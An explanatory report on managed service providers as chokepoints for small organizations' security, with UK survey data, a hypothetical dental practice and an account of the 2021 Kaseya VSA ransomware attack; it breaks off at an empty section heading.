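# Managed service providers and the security of small organizations against AI-enabled attacks

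## What managed service providers do for small organizations

A managed service provider is a firm that runs other organizations' information technology under a continuing contract. Its staff open and close accounts, keep computers up to date, back up data, answer calls for help and, in many cases, manage security. Many of its customers are small organizations, meaning businesses, charities and public bodies with fewer than 50 staff.

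Managed service providers "deliver, operate, or manage" information and communications technology for their customers, according to the US National Security Agency's summary (NSA, 2022) of *Protecting Against Cyber Threats to Managed Service Providers and their Customers* (NCSC-UK, CISA and partners, 2022). That joint advisory, from the cyber security agencies of Britain, the United States and three other countries, provides a widely used official definition. The work usually requires privileged access to customers' systems, according to a passage of the advisory that TechTarget quoted. Privileged access means administrator rights, which let the provider change almost any setting and open almost any file.

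### A month at a dental practice

A hypothetical dental practice has 20 employees, none of them IT staff. It keeps patient records and X-ray images on a small server in a back room, and its email and documents online in Microsoft 365. It pays a local provider a monthly fee.

In the first week a receptionist joins and a nurse leaves, so the provider opens an account for the receptionist and closes the nurse's. It gives the receptionist access to the appointment book but not the payroll files, and turns on two-step verification, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. A few days later Microsoft releases a batch of security updates. A technician tests them on two machines, then installs them on the rest overnight. *Choosing a managed service provider (MSP)*, a guide for small and medium-sized firms from Britain's National Cyber Security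 Centre, recommends installing fixes for critical or high-risk flaws within 14 days. The computer attached to the X-ray machine runs a version of Windows that Microsoft will soon stop updating, so the provider tells the practice manager to budget for a new computer.

Every night, software copies the patient records to off-site storage. Once a month, the technician restores a few files from it, because an untested backup may fail when it is needed. An email filter holds back suspicious messages. It also catches a genuine invoice from a dental laboratory, so a receptionist calls the help desk to have it released. NCSC gives one business day as the standard time for a provider to start work on minor requests like this, and under an hour for urgent ones.

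For example, a provider for a dental practice might get an urgent alert at nine on a Thursday evening that someone has signed in to a dentist's account from a country where none of the staff are. The provider blocks the account, ends its open sessions, checks the logs to see what the intruder opened, and then phones the practice manager. By the time the first patient arrives on Friday, the dentist has a new password and the provider has a short list of messages the intruder may have read. At the end of the month, the manager gets a two-page report on the practice's IT systems that lists failed backups, missing updates and security alerts.

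Not every contract covers all these services. NCSC lists most of them as things for a customer to ask about and write into the agreement, and warns that some cost extra. A practice on a cheap contract might have the help desk and the updates but discover after an attack that nobody was keeping logs.

### The access behind the work

The updates reached the practice through remote monitoring and management (RMM) software. A small program on each computer reports to a console at the provider. A technician can use the console to check a machine's state, install software and run commands, usually with full rights over the machine. The same console lists the machines of the provider's other customers.

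Microsoft 365 works differently, because the practice's email is stored on Microsoft's computers rather than its own. Microsoft keeps each organization's accounts, mail and files in a separate area called a tenant. The practice owns its tenant and can give the provider's staff administrator rights inside it, an arrangement called delegated administrator access. A technician signs in with an account that belongs to the provider and picks the dental practice from a list of customers, so nobody at the practice has to share a password. These rights can cover everything in the tenant or only certain tasks, such as resetting passwords. NCSC advises customers to give a provider only the permissions the job needs.

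Some of the work is done by programs that run unattended, such as one that copies the practice's mailboxes overnight. The program signs in with an application credential, a secret that identifies it to the tenant as a password identifies a person. Because nobody is there to enter a code from a phone, anyone who obtains the secret can generally sign in as the program until the secret expires or an administrator cancels it.

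### Providers, repairers, resellers and platforms

Many firms sell computer help without being managed service providers. The UK government's *Relevant managed service providers* (2025), a factsheet on its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, gives two main conditions for counting as one. The firm must manage the customer's systems on a continuing basis under a contract, and it must connect to those systems or otherwise have access to them. The work can be done remotely or at the customer's office.

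A repair technician whom the practice calls when the server breaks fails the first condition. The technician mends the server, sends a bill and has no duty to look at it again. The UK government likewise leaves out a company that installs a system and does not manage it afterwards. It also leaves out firms that sell software as a product, even where they send the occasional fix remotely, so a reseller of Microsoft licences is not a provider on the strength of the licences alone. (Many providers resell licences too, and a customer may see one invoice for both.)

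Microsoft runs the data centres and the software behind the practice's email, but the customer or a managed service provider decides which receptionist may see the payroll and helps her when she is locked out. *NCSC-UK Releases Guidance on Using MSP for Administering Cloud Services* (2023), an alert from the US cyber security agency CISA, described hiring a provider for this work as increasingly appealing. The legal line between cloud services and managed service providers is less clear. SCL's *UK Cybersecurity Reform* points out that many sellers of online software appear to be both under the European Union's NIS 2 directive.

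A managed security service provider (MSSP) sells only security services. It watches for intrusions, manages firewalls and responds to attacks, often from a staffed monitoring room called a security operations centre. The UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* counted 2,603 cyber security firms in Britain, a total that includes makers of security products as well as firms that run security for others. General providers have also moved into security, not always convincingly. "A lot of the small MSPs are rebranding themselves as security," one large company told interviewers for the UK government's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025*, adding that these providers sold tools they did not understand.

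### Four layers of dependence

The dental practice depends on its provider, the provider depends on tool vendors, and the vendors depend on cloud platforms. The practice may never have heard of these vendors or platforms.

The provider can do nearly anything to the practice's systems that the practice could do itself. It can create an administrator account, read a mailbox, install a program on every computer, turn off the antivirus software or delete the backups. It needs most of these powers for ordinary work. The practice can end the contract and withdraw the provider's access, but until then it has few ways to check how the provider uses it.

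Tool vendors such as Kaseya, ConnectWise and N-able sell providers the remote management software and other products they use for all their customers. When a vendor issues an update, the new code runs on the provider's console and often on the customers' machines as well. If the vendor hosts the console on its own servers, it also controls the system from which the provider sends commands. A flaw in the product can therefore expose both the provider and its customers, as happened with some Kaseya users and their customers in 2021. The customer normally has no contract with the vendor. NCSC tells small firms to make sure their contract with the provider states who is responsible for any third parties the provider uses.

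The top layer consists of platforms such as Microsoft's and Amazon's. Tool vendors commonly rent computing from them, so an outage or a suspended account at the platform can disable a vendor's product for every provider that uses it. The platform also sets the rules for access between the lower layers, including how broad delegated access may be, how long an application credential lasts, and whether administrators must use two-step verification. It can cancel a credential or cut off a provider's access to all its customers' tenants. The practice also uses the platform directly for email, so the layers do not form a strict sequence.

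Providers rely on very few platforms. Frontier Economics' *Managed Service Providers Market Study* (2025), research for the UK government, found that of the 5,525 providers that named suppliers on their websites, 62% mentioned Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, and 50% mentioned Amazon Web Services. A mention may only advertise expertise, so these figures are a rough guide to how many providers rely on each platform.

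### Why small organizations outsource

The practice is typical in having no IT staff. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), run yearly by two UK government departments, DSIT and the Home Office, interviewed the person most responsible for cyber security in each organization. In micro businesses, which have fewer than ten staff, that person held an IT job 3% of the time. Far more often, it was the chief executive, the owner or another senior manager. In small businesses, which have 10 to 49 staff, it was most often a general office manager, at 26%.

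Such people have other work to do, and many know they lack the necessary skills. In 2024 fieldwork for its skills study, the UK government found that 49% of businesses and 59% of charities had a gap in basic skills, which include setting up a firewall, handling personal data securely and detecting malicious software. Small firms are also less likely to close such gaps through training. Eurostat (2025) reported that 21% of small and medium-sized enterprises in the European Union gave staff any training in computing skills in 2024, compared with 73% of large ones.

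The alternative is to hire a specialist, which is expensive for an organization of 20 people. The median salary in British advertisements for core cyber security jobs was £55,000 in 2024, according to the same UK government study. One person also can't watch for alerts around the clock. That takes 168 hours a week, or about four and a half full-time staff, not counting holidays, which at that salary comes to nearly £250,000 a year. A provider can spread the cost of one night shift across all its customers. Organizations that DSIT and the Home Office interviewed said they used providers because they lacked capacity, and those with small teams valued having someone on call at all hours.

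Roughly half of UK businesses have an outside security provider of some sort, and they mostly outsource routine work. The UK government found that, among businesses that outsource any security, 85% outsource firewall setup, 82% incident response, 71% software updates, 71% secure account creation and 68% backups. The least outsourced of the nine basic tasks it listed is control over administrator rights, but 56% still let an outside firm decide who holds these rights and can therefore change everything else. Only 20% had outsourced all nine tasks, so most keep some of the work in-house.

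### How many providers there are

Britain has no official register of managed service providers, and its standard industrial classification has no code for them. Frontier Economics therefore used software to search company websites for the terms providers use to describe their services, then checked the results against the companies register. It found 12,867 active providers in March 2025, with about 344,000 people working in managed services. The method misses sole traders and depends on what firms choose to advertise. An earlier study found 11,492 providers, but most of the difference comes from better searching, and only 239 of the firms were newly founded.

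Most of these companies are very small. Of the 10,843 whose size Frontier Economics could establish, 65% were micro businesses and 24% were small ones, so nearly nine in ten had fewer than 50 staff. The 321 large firms, including BT, IBM and Capgemini, employed just over half of the sector's workers. Frontier Economics also attributes 86% of revenue to the large firms. That share is probably too high, since revenue figures existed for only 12% of the companies and small ones are often exempt from publishing them.

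Of the providers that name the sectors they serve, 24% list hospitals and medical practices. Based on these numbers, the dental practice's provider is less likely to be a national company than a firm of about the practice's own size or smaller, which might have eight technicians and administrator access to the systems of several dozen customers.

### Two meanings of "AI security"

A provider that offers the practice "AI security" may mean one of two things. The first is defence against AI-enabled attacks, in which AI does a material part of the work, such as finding flaws in software, writing deceptive messages or running the intrusion. For example, the practice might receive an error-free email that appears to come from its dental laboratory and gives new bank details for the laboratory's invoices. Most organizations that DSIT and the Home Office interviewed in late 2025 did not know of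 any AI use in the attacks they had seen, but they assumed AI had been used and worried that fraudulent emails with fewer grammatical mistakes would get past their staff.

The other meaning is the organization's own safe use of AI tools. A dentist who pastes a patient's notes into a public chatbot creates a security problem without any attacker. So does a manager who lets an AI agent read and send the practice's email without limits on what it may do. An agent is a model that uses tools and takes a series of actions with little human input. By May 2026, government cyber security bodies had begun to issue guidance on agents, according to *Phishing most prevalent cyber attack confirms UK survey* (2026) from ICAEW, the English and Welsh accountants' institute. DSIT and the Home Office found that only 24% of businesses using, adopting or considering AI had security measures for it, while 38%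 planned some within a year and 31% had no plans.

Banning every AI tool would not stop the practice from receiving the false invoice, and even an excellent email filter would not prevent patient notes from leaking through a chatbot. The provider tends to handle both problems because it runs the filter and often controls which programs may connect to the practice's cloud tenant. An AI agent that reads the practice's mailboxes overnight may well sign in with an application credential, as the backup program does.

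## What makes a provider a chokepoint

The dental practice shares its provider with several dozen other organizations. A technician who can reset a password at the practice, or anyone who steals that technician's login, can also reset one at the accountant's office next door if it uses the same provider. This makes the provider a chokepoint, meaning that many organizations depend on it and an attacker or a rule can reach them all through it. A firm is a chokepoint if it meets four conditions: reach, control, low substitutability and identifiability.

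Reach means that many organizations depend on the firm. There is no natural cut-off for how many, since eighty customers are a lot for one town and hardly any for a country. It therefore makes sense to ask both whether a firm is a chokepoint and for whom.

Control means the provider can change its customers' systems, for instance by creating an account or deleting a backup. An electricity company can cut off a dental practice's power, but it cannot read the practice's X-rays.

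Low substitutability means that customers cannot leave quickly. Changing providers would probably take the practice weeks, whereas an intruder may need only a night. The practice would have to find a new firm, serve out its notice and transfer its passwords and licences. The new technicians would then have to replace the old firm's monitoring program on every computer.

Identifiability means that outsiders can find and contact the firm, whether with a forged email or a legal notice. This is easier for an attacker, who needs only one provider and can choose from the many that advertise, than for a regulator that wants to write to every provider and could not be sure of having a full list. According to Frontier Economics, the UK government's two counts of providers, made about a year and a half apart, had only 7,837 firms in common. Another 4,536 firms already existed in 2023 but appeared only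 in the later count, because the first search missed them or because they began offering managed services afterwards.

### Earlier uses of the word

"Chokepoint" originally meant a narrow sea passage, such as the Strait of Hormuz or the Suez Canal. *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power*, a Wilson Center article, extends the term to supply chains and digital systems that rely on a few critical nodes.

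The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, gave "chokepoint" a more exact meaning. They argued that global networks of finance and information run through a few hubs, though many scholars had described these networks as decentralized. Each new member prefers the network that everyone else already uses, and no member can easily leave alone. Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange international payments. European and American banks built it in the 1970s, partly to avoid depending on a system owned by one New York bank. By 2016, about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used SWIFT.

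According to Farrell and Newman, a government with authority over such a hub can read what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, and cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, the government needs legal jurisdiction over the hub and institutions capable of acting on it. The United States and its allies together had both over SWIFT. With the internet, the United States could make companies hand over information, but it had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off.

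Farrell and Newman's idea of a chokepoint needs some adjustment to fit managed services. Their chokepoint is used to deny others access to a network, whereas an attacker who takes over a provider gains access and can read, alter or lock whatever the provider could. Their argument also covers networks that rely on a few intermediaries, not commodity markets with many suppliers and no shared infrastructure. Britain's provider market, with nearly 13,000 mostly tiny firms, looks closer to the markets they exclude. The theory fits tool vendors and cloud platforms better, because thousands of otherwise unconnected providers rely on the same few.

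Tusikov's *Chokepoints*, a doctoral thesis that became a book in 2016, examines how governments use such firms as regulators. It covers eight agreements from 2010 to 2013 under which companies such as Google and PayPal acted against websites selling counterfeit goods. The agreements were officially voluntary, but Tusikov calls that label a deliberate misnomer because officials and the owners of trademarks and copyrights had pressured the companies to sign. According to Bannerman's 2019 review of the book, payment companies overcame their reluctance after the City of London Police threatened them with money-laundering charges. The book's chapter *Revenue Chokepoints* explains that these companies were effective enforcers because a website that lost Visa, MasterCard or PayPal had few other ways to take payments.

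Online marketplaces also mistakenly removed lawful goods along with counterfeits, Bannerman notes, because they lacked the expertise to tell them apart. Under these agreements, PayPal was acting against some of its own customers, who had every reason to evade it. A security rule that made providers keep better logs would instead benefit customers like the dental practice, though the practice might still object to the price.

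### Single points of failure, monopolies and systemically important firms

A single point of failure is a part whose breakdown stops the whole system. Farrell and Newman recall that in 2008 a ship's anchor cut two undersea cables off Egypt, and much of the internet in the Middle East and South Asia went down. Nobody could have used those cables to create an account on a dental practice's computers, but a provider has that kind of access, and the main danger is that the wrong person will use it. If the provider closed tomorrow, the practice's computers would keep working for days or weeks, and problems would build up slowly as updates and backups lapsed.

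A provider can be a chokepoint with a tiny market share because it can change nearly everything on its customers' computers. One with 80 business customers serves about one in every 18,000 of the businesses that DSIT and the Home Office cover in their yearly survey, far too few to set market prices. *Hub Power and Hub(uses)* (Agranat and Gal, 2026) makes a similar distinction in competition law. It uses "hub power" for influence that comes from a participant's position in a network rather than from dominance of a market, and warns that the usual measures of market power can miss it. It proposes checking, among other things, for countervailing power, which is everyone else's ability to resist. A practice with 20 staff has little power to resist its provider beyond its right to leave.

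The term "systemically important" comes from banking, where regulators use it for institutions whose collapse would damage the wider economy. The test is the size of the damage to everyone else. All 80 customers of a small provider could lose their data in one night without any effect on national output, so the provider would fail this test while remaining a chokepoint for those 80. A large supermarket chain might pass it without holding a single password to another firm's systems. (How much worse it is for 80 firms to suffer together than separately is a question about concentration risk.)

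### How many small organizations have a provider

The best British evidence on providers' reach is the survey by DSIT and the Home Office. Between August and December 2025, the departments asked a random sample of 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities whether they had an external cyber security provider.

| Type of organization | Share with an external cyber security provider |
|---|---|
| Micro businesses (1 to 9 staff) | 44% |
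| Small businesses (10 to 49 staff) | 64% |
| Medium businesses (50 to 249 staff) | 70% |
| Large businesses (250 staff or more) | 42% |
| All businesses | 48% |
| Charities | 25% |

Large businesses probably rely more on their own specialists. The figure for micro businesses was 39% a year earlier, so the smallest firms are catching up. They make up most of the business population, so the overall 48% is a fair approximation for businesses with fewer than 50 staff. The survey represents roughly 1.4 million businesses, and 48% of them is about 680,000.

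The question does not ask specifically about managed service providers. A business whose provider looks after its email and laptops might answer no because it thinks of that work as IT support rather than security. Another might answer yes because a consultant visits once a year. The first answer would understate the number of organizations with a managed service provider and the second would overstate it, so the percentages are a rough guide to that number.

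WatchGuard's *SMBs Hit a Cybersecurity Breaking Point as 91% Fear AI-Driven Attacks*, a press release from a company that sells security products through providers, also reports a figure of 48%, though the match with the British figure is a coincidence. This is the share of organizations in an April 2026 online survey that relied on managed service providers "to supplement their internal teams." WatchGuard surveyed 842 people in 20 countries, an average of about 42 per country, at organizations with 2 to 2,499 staff. The release gives no separate result for organizations with fewer than 50. All the respondents were IT or cyber security professionals, so a business like the dental practice, which employs none, could hardly have taken part.

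Surveys like WatchGuard's have known weaknesses. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report* says other surveys represent the British population poorly for reasons that include online-only data collection, small national samples in multi-country studies and the omission of the smallest organizations. WatchGuard also has a commercial interest in the result, which its release presents as part of a broad shift towards providers. The survey is some evidence that organizations with IT staff also buy outside help, but it cannot show how many small organizations have a provider.

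### Organizations without a provider

By the British figures, 56% of micro businesses, 36% of small businesses and 75% of charities have no external security provider. Some will have a capable employee, or a provider they don't count as doing security. In many others, whoever runs the organization does the work. At 35% of charities, the person most responsible for cyber security is a trustee, according to DSIT and the Home Office, and trustees are usually unpaid volunteers. Money is part of the reason, and so is lack of interest, since 30% of micro businesses call cyber security a low priority.

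Charities give some idea of what security work may go undone without a provider. 45% of charities have firewalls covering their whole network, compared with 74% of businesses, and 20% have a policy of installing security updates within 14 days, compared with 34% of businesses. The lack of a provider cannot explain all of the gap, because many charities are also very small and have little equipment to protect.

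The survey leaves out sole traders, most public bodies and businesses with no IT or online presence. The table therefore omits a self-employed plumber who sends invoices from a phone and probably has no provider. People like this still depend on the companies that run their email and store their files, as do most charities (57% back up data to a cloud service). A rule that applied only to providers would not protect people without one, although an attack on a provider would not spread to them.

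### What attackers and governments look for

For an attacker, a chokepoint is a way into many victims at once. The attacker can choose any provider in any country and needs to succeed only once. A provider's usefulness to the attacker depends on how much its access opens and how well it guards that access. How hard the provider is to replace matters little in an attack that lasts a single night, because no customer could switch that quickly.

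For a government, a chokepoint is a place where one rule changes many organizations. Suppose a government wanted every small business to use two-step verification, which 43% of micro businesses now require in some form. Persuading owners one by one would be difficult because official advice reaches few of them. When DSIT and the Home Office asked organizations where they got information on cyber security, 1% of businesses named the National Cyber Security Centre, while 27% named an outside consultant or provider. A provider can also turn the setting on for all its customers if their contracts allow it, though some may complain.

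To use a chokepoint in this way, a government needs a list of the firms, legal authority over them and enough inspectors to check compliance. Unlike an attacker, it also has to worry about customers switching providers. If a rule covers only some providers and raises their prices, customers can move over the following year to firms it doesn't cover. The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, for example, would exempt most providers with fewer than 50 staff. The bill was still in Parliament in late November 2026, when the Commons considered amendments from the Lords, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

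The firms that most attract attackers may therefore be poor targets for regulation. Attackers can choose among thousands of small, thinly staffed firms, but regulating them all would take a great deal of paperwork. A large company with a good security team and a legal department might be an excellent place to apply a rule, even though it might discourage attackers.

### Five hard cases

The four conditions give different results for five kinds of firm that small organizations deal with, directly or indirectly.

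| Firm | Reach | Control | Hard to leave quickly | Identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider with 12 staff | 80 customers | Yes | Yes | Easily by an attacker, less so by a government |
| Tool vendor | Thousands of providers and their customers | Yes, through its software | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft, as cloud platform | Very large | Yes, within its own services | Yes | Yes |
| Reseller without administrator access | Often many customers | No | Usually not | Yes |
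| Cyber insurer | Often many customers | No | Only until renewal | Yes |

The 12-person provider is a chokepoint for its 80 customers. If each customer has 20 staff, one stolen administrator login could expose the accounts of 1,600 people. Round-the-clock monitoring would occupy more than a third of the provider's workforce, so probably nobody is watching overnight unless it pays another firm to do so. The provider is a much weaker chokepoint for regulation, because a government would have to find it along with thousands like it, and reaching this one would change the habits of only 80 organizations.

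A tool vendor reaches far more organizations than a single provider does. WatchGuard says it serves more than 25,000 providers, which protect over 1.5 million customers, or about 60 each. A vendor's control over those customers' systems depends on the product. Remote management software can run commands on every machine it manages, while a tool that only filters email exposes only the email. Providers also cannot replace a vendor quickly, because a firm with 80 customers of 20 computers each would have to change the software on 1,600 machines. Such vendors are few and well known, which makes them convenient for attackers to target and for governments to work through. The main obstacle for a government is that the vendor may be in another country.

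Microsoft fully meets all four conditions. It can require every administrator to use two-step verification, and no small business will give up its email system over that. But the provider still matters, because Microsoft's control largely stops at its own products. Microsoft does not test the backups of the server in a dental practice's back room, and it cannot know that a nurse left last week and should no longer have an account. Microsoft is presumably also much harder to break into than a 12-person firm. Jurisdiction again limits what a government can do. Farrell and Newman find that the hubs of global networks are disproportionately in rich countries, above all the United States, and that few powers besides the United States, the European Union and increasingly China can exploit them. A smaller country can ask Microsoft for changes but has little power to insist on them.

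The reseller shows why the definition needs to include control. It may send licence invoices to more organizations than any local provider serves. An intruder in its systems could steal customer lists and send convincing false invoices, but would have no direct way into the customers' computers. However, if the reseller set up a customer's tenant and kept administrator rights afterwards, it would meet the control condition for that customer, regardless of how the contract described it.

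Cyber insurers also reach many small organizations. About 45% of micro businesses and 55% of small ones have some cover against cyber risks, usually as part of a broader policy, according to DSIT and the Home Office. Insurers can also influence security, and some organizations told interviewers that they needed Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections, to get affordable cover. But an insurer can only set terms and raise prices. The customer or its provider has to make the changes, and a customer who dislikes the terms can switch insurers at renewal or go without cover. A government can therefore use insurers to encourage better security, but they aren't chokepoints. An attacker who broke into an insurer would learn who has cover and for how much, which would help in setting a ransom, but would still have to find another way into each customer's systems.

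## How one compromise reaches many customers: Kaseya and after

On Friday 2 July 2021, attackers disrupted businesses in at least 17 countries, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021). They used VSA, remote management software made by the Miami company Kaseya. Most of the victims had no dealings with Kaseya, but their managed service providers had bought VSA, and the attackers took over the providers' VSA servers to reach their customers.

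Some providers used a VSA console that Kaseya hosted in its cloud. Others ran the on-premises version on their own servers and had to install Kaseya's updates themselves. Kaseya found that the attackers had broken into only the on-premises servers.

### The flaws reported that spring

The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), whose volunteers look for security flaws and warn the people at risk, had found part of the weakness three months earlier. Its own publications differ on the dates and the number of flaws. *DIVD gives full disclosure in Kaseya case* (Sterk, 2022) states that the researcher Wietse Boonstra discovered "several" flaws in April 2021. The institute's case file, *DIVD-2021-00011* (Oudshoorn), dates the start of the research to 1 April. The fullest account, *Report DIVD-2021-00002* (Janssen, 2021), states that Boonstra found six flaws on 23 March and a seventh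 on 2 April. Sources that count six have probably left out the later discovery, and those that date everything to April may be relying on the case file.

DIVD told Kaseya about the flaw on 6 April. A scan two days later found 1,799 vulnerable servers connected to the internet, so DIVD also had to decide whether to warn the providers that ran them. Breedijk (2021), in *Kaseya VSA Limited Disclosure*, compared the flaw to a fault that lets anyone open and start a car by kicking the bumper in the right place. If the finder warns every owner, thieves will soon hear of it too. DIVD therefore did not warn the providers and waited for Kaseya to fix the flaw. TechTarget's *Dutch researchers shed new light on Kaseya vulnerabilities* raised the possibility that news of the flaw leaked anyway. The attackers could also have found it themselves, as Boonstra had.

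Kaseya fixed four of the seven flaws in April and May. (DIVD's documents give different dates for some releases, perhaps because Kaseya updated its cloud before sending the fixes to on-premises customers.) The most serious of the other three could leak login credentials, and Janssen lists it with the maximum severity score of 10. Kaseya fixed it in its own cloud on 26 June, 81 days after DIVD's first message. On-premises customers were still waiting for that fix six days later, when the attackers used the flaw together with another one, making it a zero-day, a flaw exploited before a fix is available to the people using the software.

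Breedijk nevertheless called Kaseya's response "on point and timely" and compared it favourably with other vendors' responses. DIVD had tested the patches and had nothing to sell, so its praise has some credibility, but it was also partly defending its own decision to wait for Kaseya.

### The afternoon of 2 July

Ransomware began to spread from on-premises VSA servers at about 11 a.m. US Eastern time, according to a warning from the security firm Huntress reported in The CyberWire's *The Kaseya ransomware attack*. It was the Friday of the Fourth of July weekend, 5 p.m. in Stockholm, and Sophos' *Independence Day* notes that many businesses had staff who were already off or preparing to leave. Ransomware encrypts files so that their owner cannot open them without a key, which the attackers offer to sell. This ransomware came from REvil, a gang that supplied it to partners called affiliates,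 who carried out the attacks.

Once the attackers controlled a provider's VSA server, they could send ransomware to its customers without breaking into each one separately. The VSA program on each customer's computer carries out any task the server sends, "without question," as Sophos put it. Kaseya found, in an incident report quoted by TechTarget, that the attackers had used VSA's standard functions to deliver the ransomware. If the dental practice's provider had been one of the victims, the ransomware would have arrived the same way as the monthly security updates.

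Kaseya (2021) reported that it learned of a possible attack at about 2 p.m. and acted within an hour, shutting down its cloud service as a precaution. CISA's *Kaseya Ransomware Attack* repeats the company's finding that no cloud customers were compromised. The fix of 26 June may have protected them, or the attackers may never have tried to get in that way.

Kaseya could not turn off the on-premises servers itself, so it had to ask their owners to. It called in DIVD, whose volunteers repeatedly scanned the internet for VSA servers and warned the firms running them. The scans also picked up a customer number from each server, which Kaseya could match to a name and use to tell the customer exactly which machine to turn off. According to *Kaseya Case Update 2* (Gevers, 2021), the number of servers reachable from the internet fell over 48 hours from more than 2,200 to fewer than 140, and to zero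 in the Netherlands. Breedijk acknowledged that the warning came too late for some providers.

Kaseya claimed that its quick response had saved thousands of small and medium-sized businesses. Nobody can say how many of them the attackers would otherwise have hit, but DIVD's scans show that most of the exposed servers went offline that weekend.

### How many organizations the attackers reached

Kaseya first counted fewer than 40 direct victims among its customers (Fortune, 2021). By late Monday 5 July, it counted fewer than 60, with fewer than 1,500 businesses affected downstream, according to a statement quoted by Rapid7 (2021). Gately (2021) reported about 50 direct victims, about 35 of them managed service providers. The others presumably used VSA to manage their own computers.

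Some people doubted Kaseya's count, which the company had an interest in keeping low. Security experts told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it was too early to know the total because so many offices were closed for the holiday. Dark Reading noted that one provider, JustTech, had 100 affected customers, and reasoned that 30 to 70 direct victims could easily mean a total above 1,500 to 2,000. That would follow if JustTech were typical. But JustTech and another provider, Progressive Computing, had 180 affected customers between them. If there were 35 providers, the other 33 would need to average 40 each for a total of 1,500, which is plausible for firms of this kind. Sophos had evidence of more than 70 providers but only about 350 further organizations, possibly because a security company sees only some of the victims. Kaseya's total is a reasonable working figure, though it rests on the company's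 own information.

REvil claimed to have infected more than a million devices. Progressive Computing's customers had about 30 computers each, and 1,500 organizations of that size would have about 45,000. Some victims were much larger, but reaching a million would take a great many of them.

Even 1,500 organizations were a small share of those that attackers could reach through VSA. Kaseya estimated that 800,000 to 1,000,000 businesses, most of them small, depended on its software, so the attackers hit at most about one in 500.

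The best-known victim was Coop, a Swedish grocery chain with 800 shops. The attack reached Coop through Visma, a Norwegian software company that it relied on for some of its systems. The cash registers stopped working, and most of the shops closed for the weekend. Wikipedia's article *Kaseya VSA ransomware attack* says that the closures lasted almost a week and that some of the shops were the only place to buy food in their village. Coop did not pay a ransom and rebuilt its systems from scratch. The attack also reportedly took more than 100 kindergartens in New Zealand offline.

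### The ransom, the key and the conviction

The attackers asked small businesses for about $45,000 each and larger organizations for up to $5 million, according to Anderson's *Kaseya Supply Chain Attack on MSPs Sees REvil Ransomware Delivered*. REvil also offered to sell a universal key to every victim's files for $70 million in Bitcoin. That is close to what 1,500 small businesses would have paid at $45,000 each.

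REvil's websites went offline on 13 July, although they later returned. On 23 July Kaseya announced that it had received a universal key from an unnamed "trusted third party" and was helping victims restore their files, according to Wikipedia. By then, three weeks after the attack, Coop had reopened and many providers had rebuilt their customers' computers from backups.

In 2024 a court sentenced one of the attackers to 13 years in prison and ordered $16 million in restitution, according to *An MSP Hero*, an article from the backup software vendor Axcient. Even if the attacker could pay it all, an even split among 1,500 organizations would give each less than $11,000.

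### Seventeen days at Progressive Computing

Progressive Computing, a provider in Yonkers, New York, had 80 customers at the time of the attack, and the ransomware encrypted systems at all of them. Robert Cioffi, a co-founder, froze for ten minutes when he found out, according to CRN's *Kaseya Ransomware Victim Speaks Out*.

TechTarget's *MSP shares details of Kaseya VSA ransomware attack, recovery* puts the number of computers affected at more than 2,000. Axcient's *Partner Success Story* gives 2,500, including 250 servers. It also reports that the ransomware encrypted the provider's own systems, so the attack hit the firm that 80 organizations would normally have called for help.

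Progressive had backups, but it had to restore 80 customers at the same time. It normally worked on many computers at once through VSA, which Kaseya had told everyone to keep switched off. According to CISA, Kaseya began restoring service only on 11 July, nine days after the attack. Volunteers from other providers helped Progressive restore most of the computers in 17 days. If "most" meant 2,000 machines, that was nearly 120 a day.

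Axcient, whose backup product Progressive used, says Progressive recovered 100% of its data in those 17 days. CRN says it recovered "most" of the machines. Both can be true, since a customer's data may be safe on a backup before a technician has rebuilt every laptop, but CRN's account is safer to repeat because Axcient's is advertising.

JustTech had a similar problem. It had clean backups from the morning of the attack but no quick way to send so much data to 100 customers. It copied the data to hard drives, and employees with no technical training drove them to customers' offices, where technicians were waiting to reinstall everything. JustTech had planned for such attacks but "never envisioned we would need to do everyone at once," it told Dark Reading.

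A provider normally plans its staffing on the assumption that customers will have emergencies at different times. An attack through the provider creates emergencies for many customers at once, and for most of the 17 days the limit on Progressive's recovery was probably the number of skilled people available.

Cioffi later founded MSP911.org, through which providers help others in the same position. When attackers misused a credential belonging to ConnectWise's Cloud Backup service in October 2026, he checked whether his customers had been hit again. His team established within hours that they were safe, according to *MSPs Scramble To Determine Microsoft 365 Tenant Impact* (Burke, 2026).

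### Was it a supply-chain attack?

Many early reports called the Kaseya attack a supply-chain attack, and some security specialists objected within hours, as Risk Based Security's *What is a Supply Chain Anyway?* (2021) recounts. In the strict sense, a supply-chain attack alters a product before it reaches the buyer. The standard example is the attack on the software company SolarWinds, which came to light in 2020. Intruders got into the system where SolarWinds assembled its software and added their own code, which SolarWinds then sent to customers in a genuine update.

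Kaseya found no evidence that anyone had changed VSA's code, so The CyberWire concluded that this was not a supply-chain attack "in the narrowest sense of the term." The security firm Flashpoint also doubted the label. Part of the confusion arose because the ransomware reached customers' computers in what looked like an update. Kaseya had not issued the update; it came from the provider's server, which the attackers controlled.

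Sonatype's *Kaseya Ransomware* defends calling the incident a supply chain attack. It agrees that the case differs from SolarWinds, but argues that all such attacks target a supplier to reach many organizations further down. A provider's management software is also an outside service to which the customer gives highly trusted access, which Sonatype considers close to the definition of a supply chain. CCDCOE's *Kaseya VSA ransomware attack (2021)*, a cyber law reference work, records the disagreement and also calls the incident a supply chain attack.

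The disagreement depends partly on whether one takes the position of the provider or its customers. The attackers directly targeted a flawed server that Progressive Computing ran itself. Its 80 customers had no such server, and the ransomware reached them through their supplier.

The label matters because the two kinds of attack call for different precautions. SolarWinds customers who promptly installed the altered update put themselves at risk. With a flaw like Kaseya's, prompt updating is the right habit, and a provider can also protect itself by keeping the server off the open internet. To prevent a second SolarWinds, a vendor has to secure the systems where it builds its software. Kaseya needed to find and fix flaws faster, and even a perfectly secure build process would not have stopped the attack on 2 July. A government rule against "supply-chain attacks" written with only SolarWinds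 in mind could miss the kind of attack that hit Progressive's customers.

### A weak add-on: the SCKit campaign

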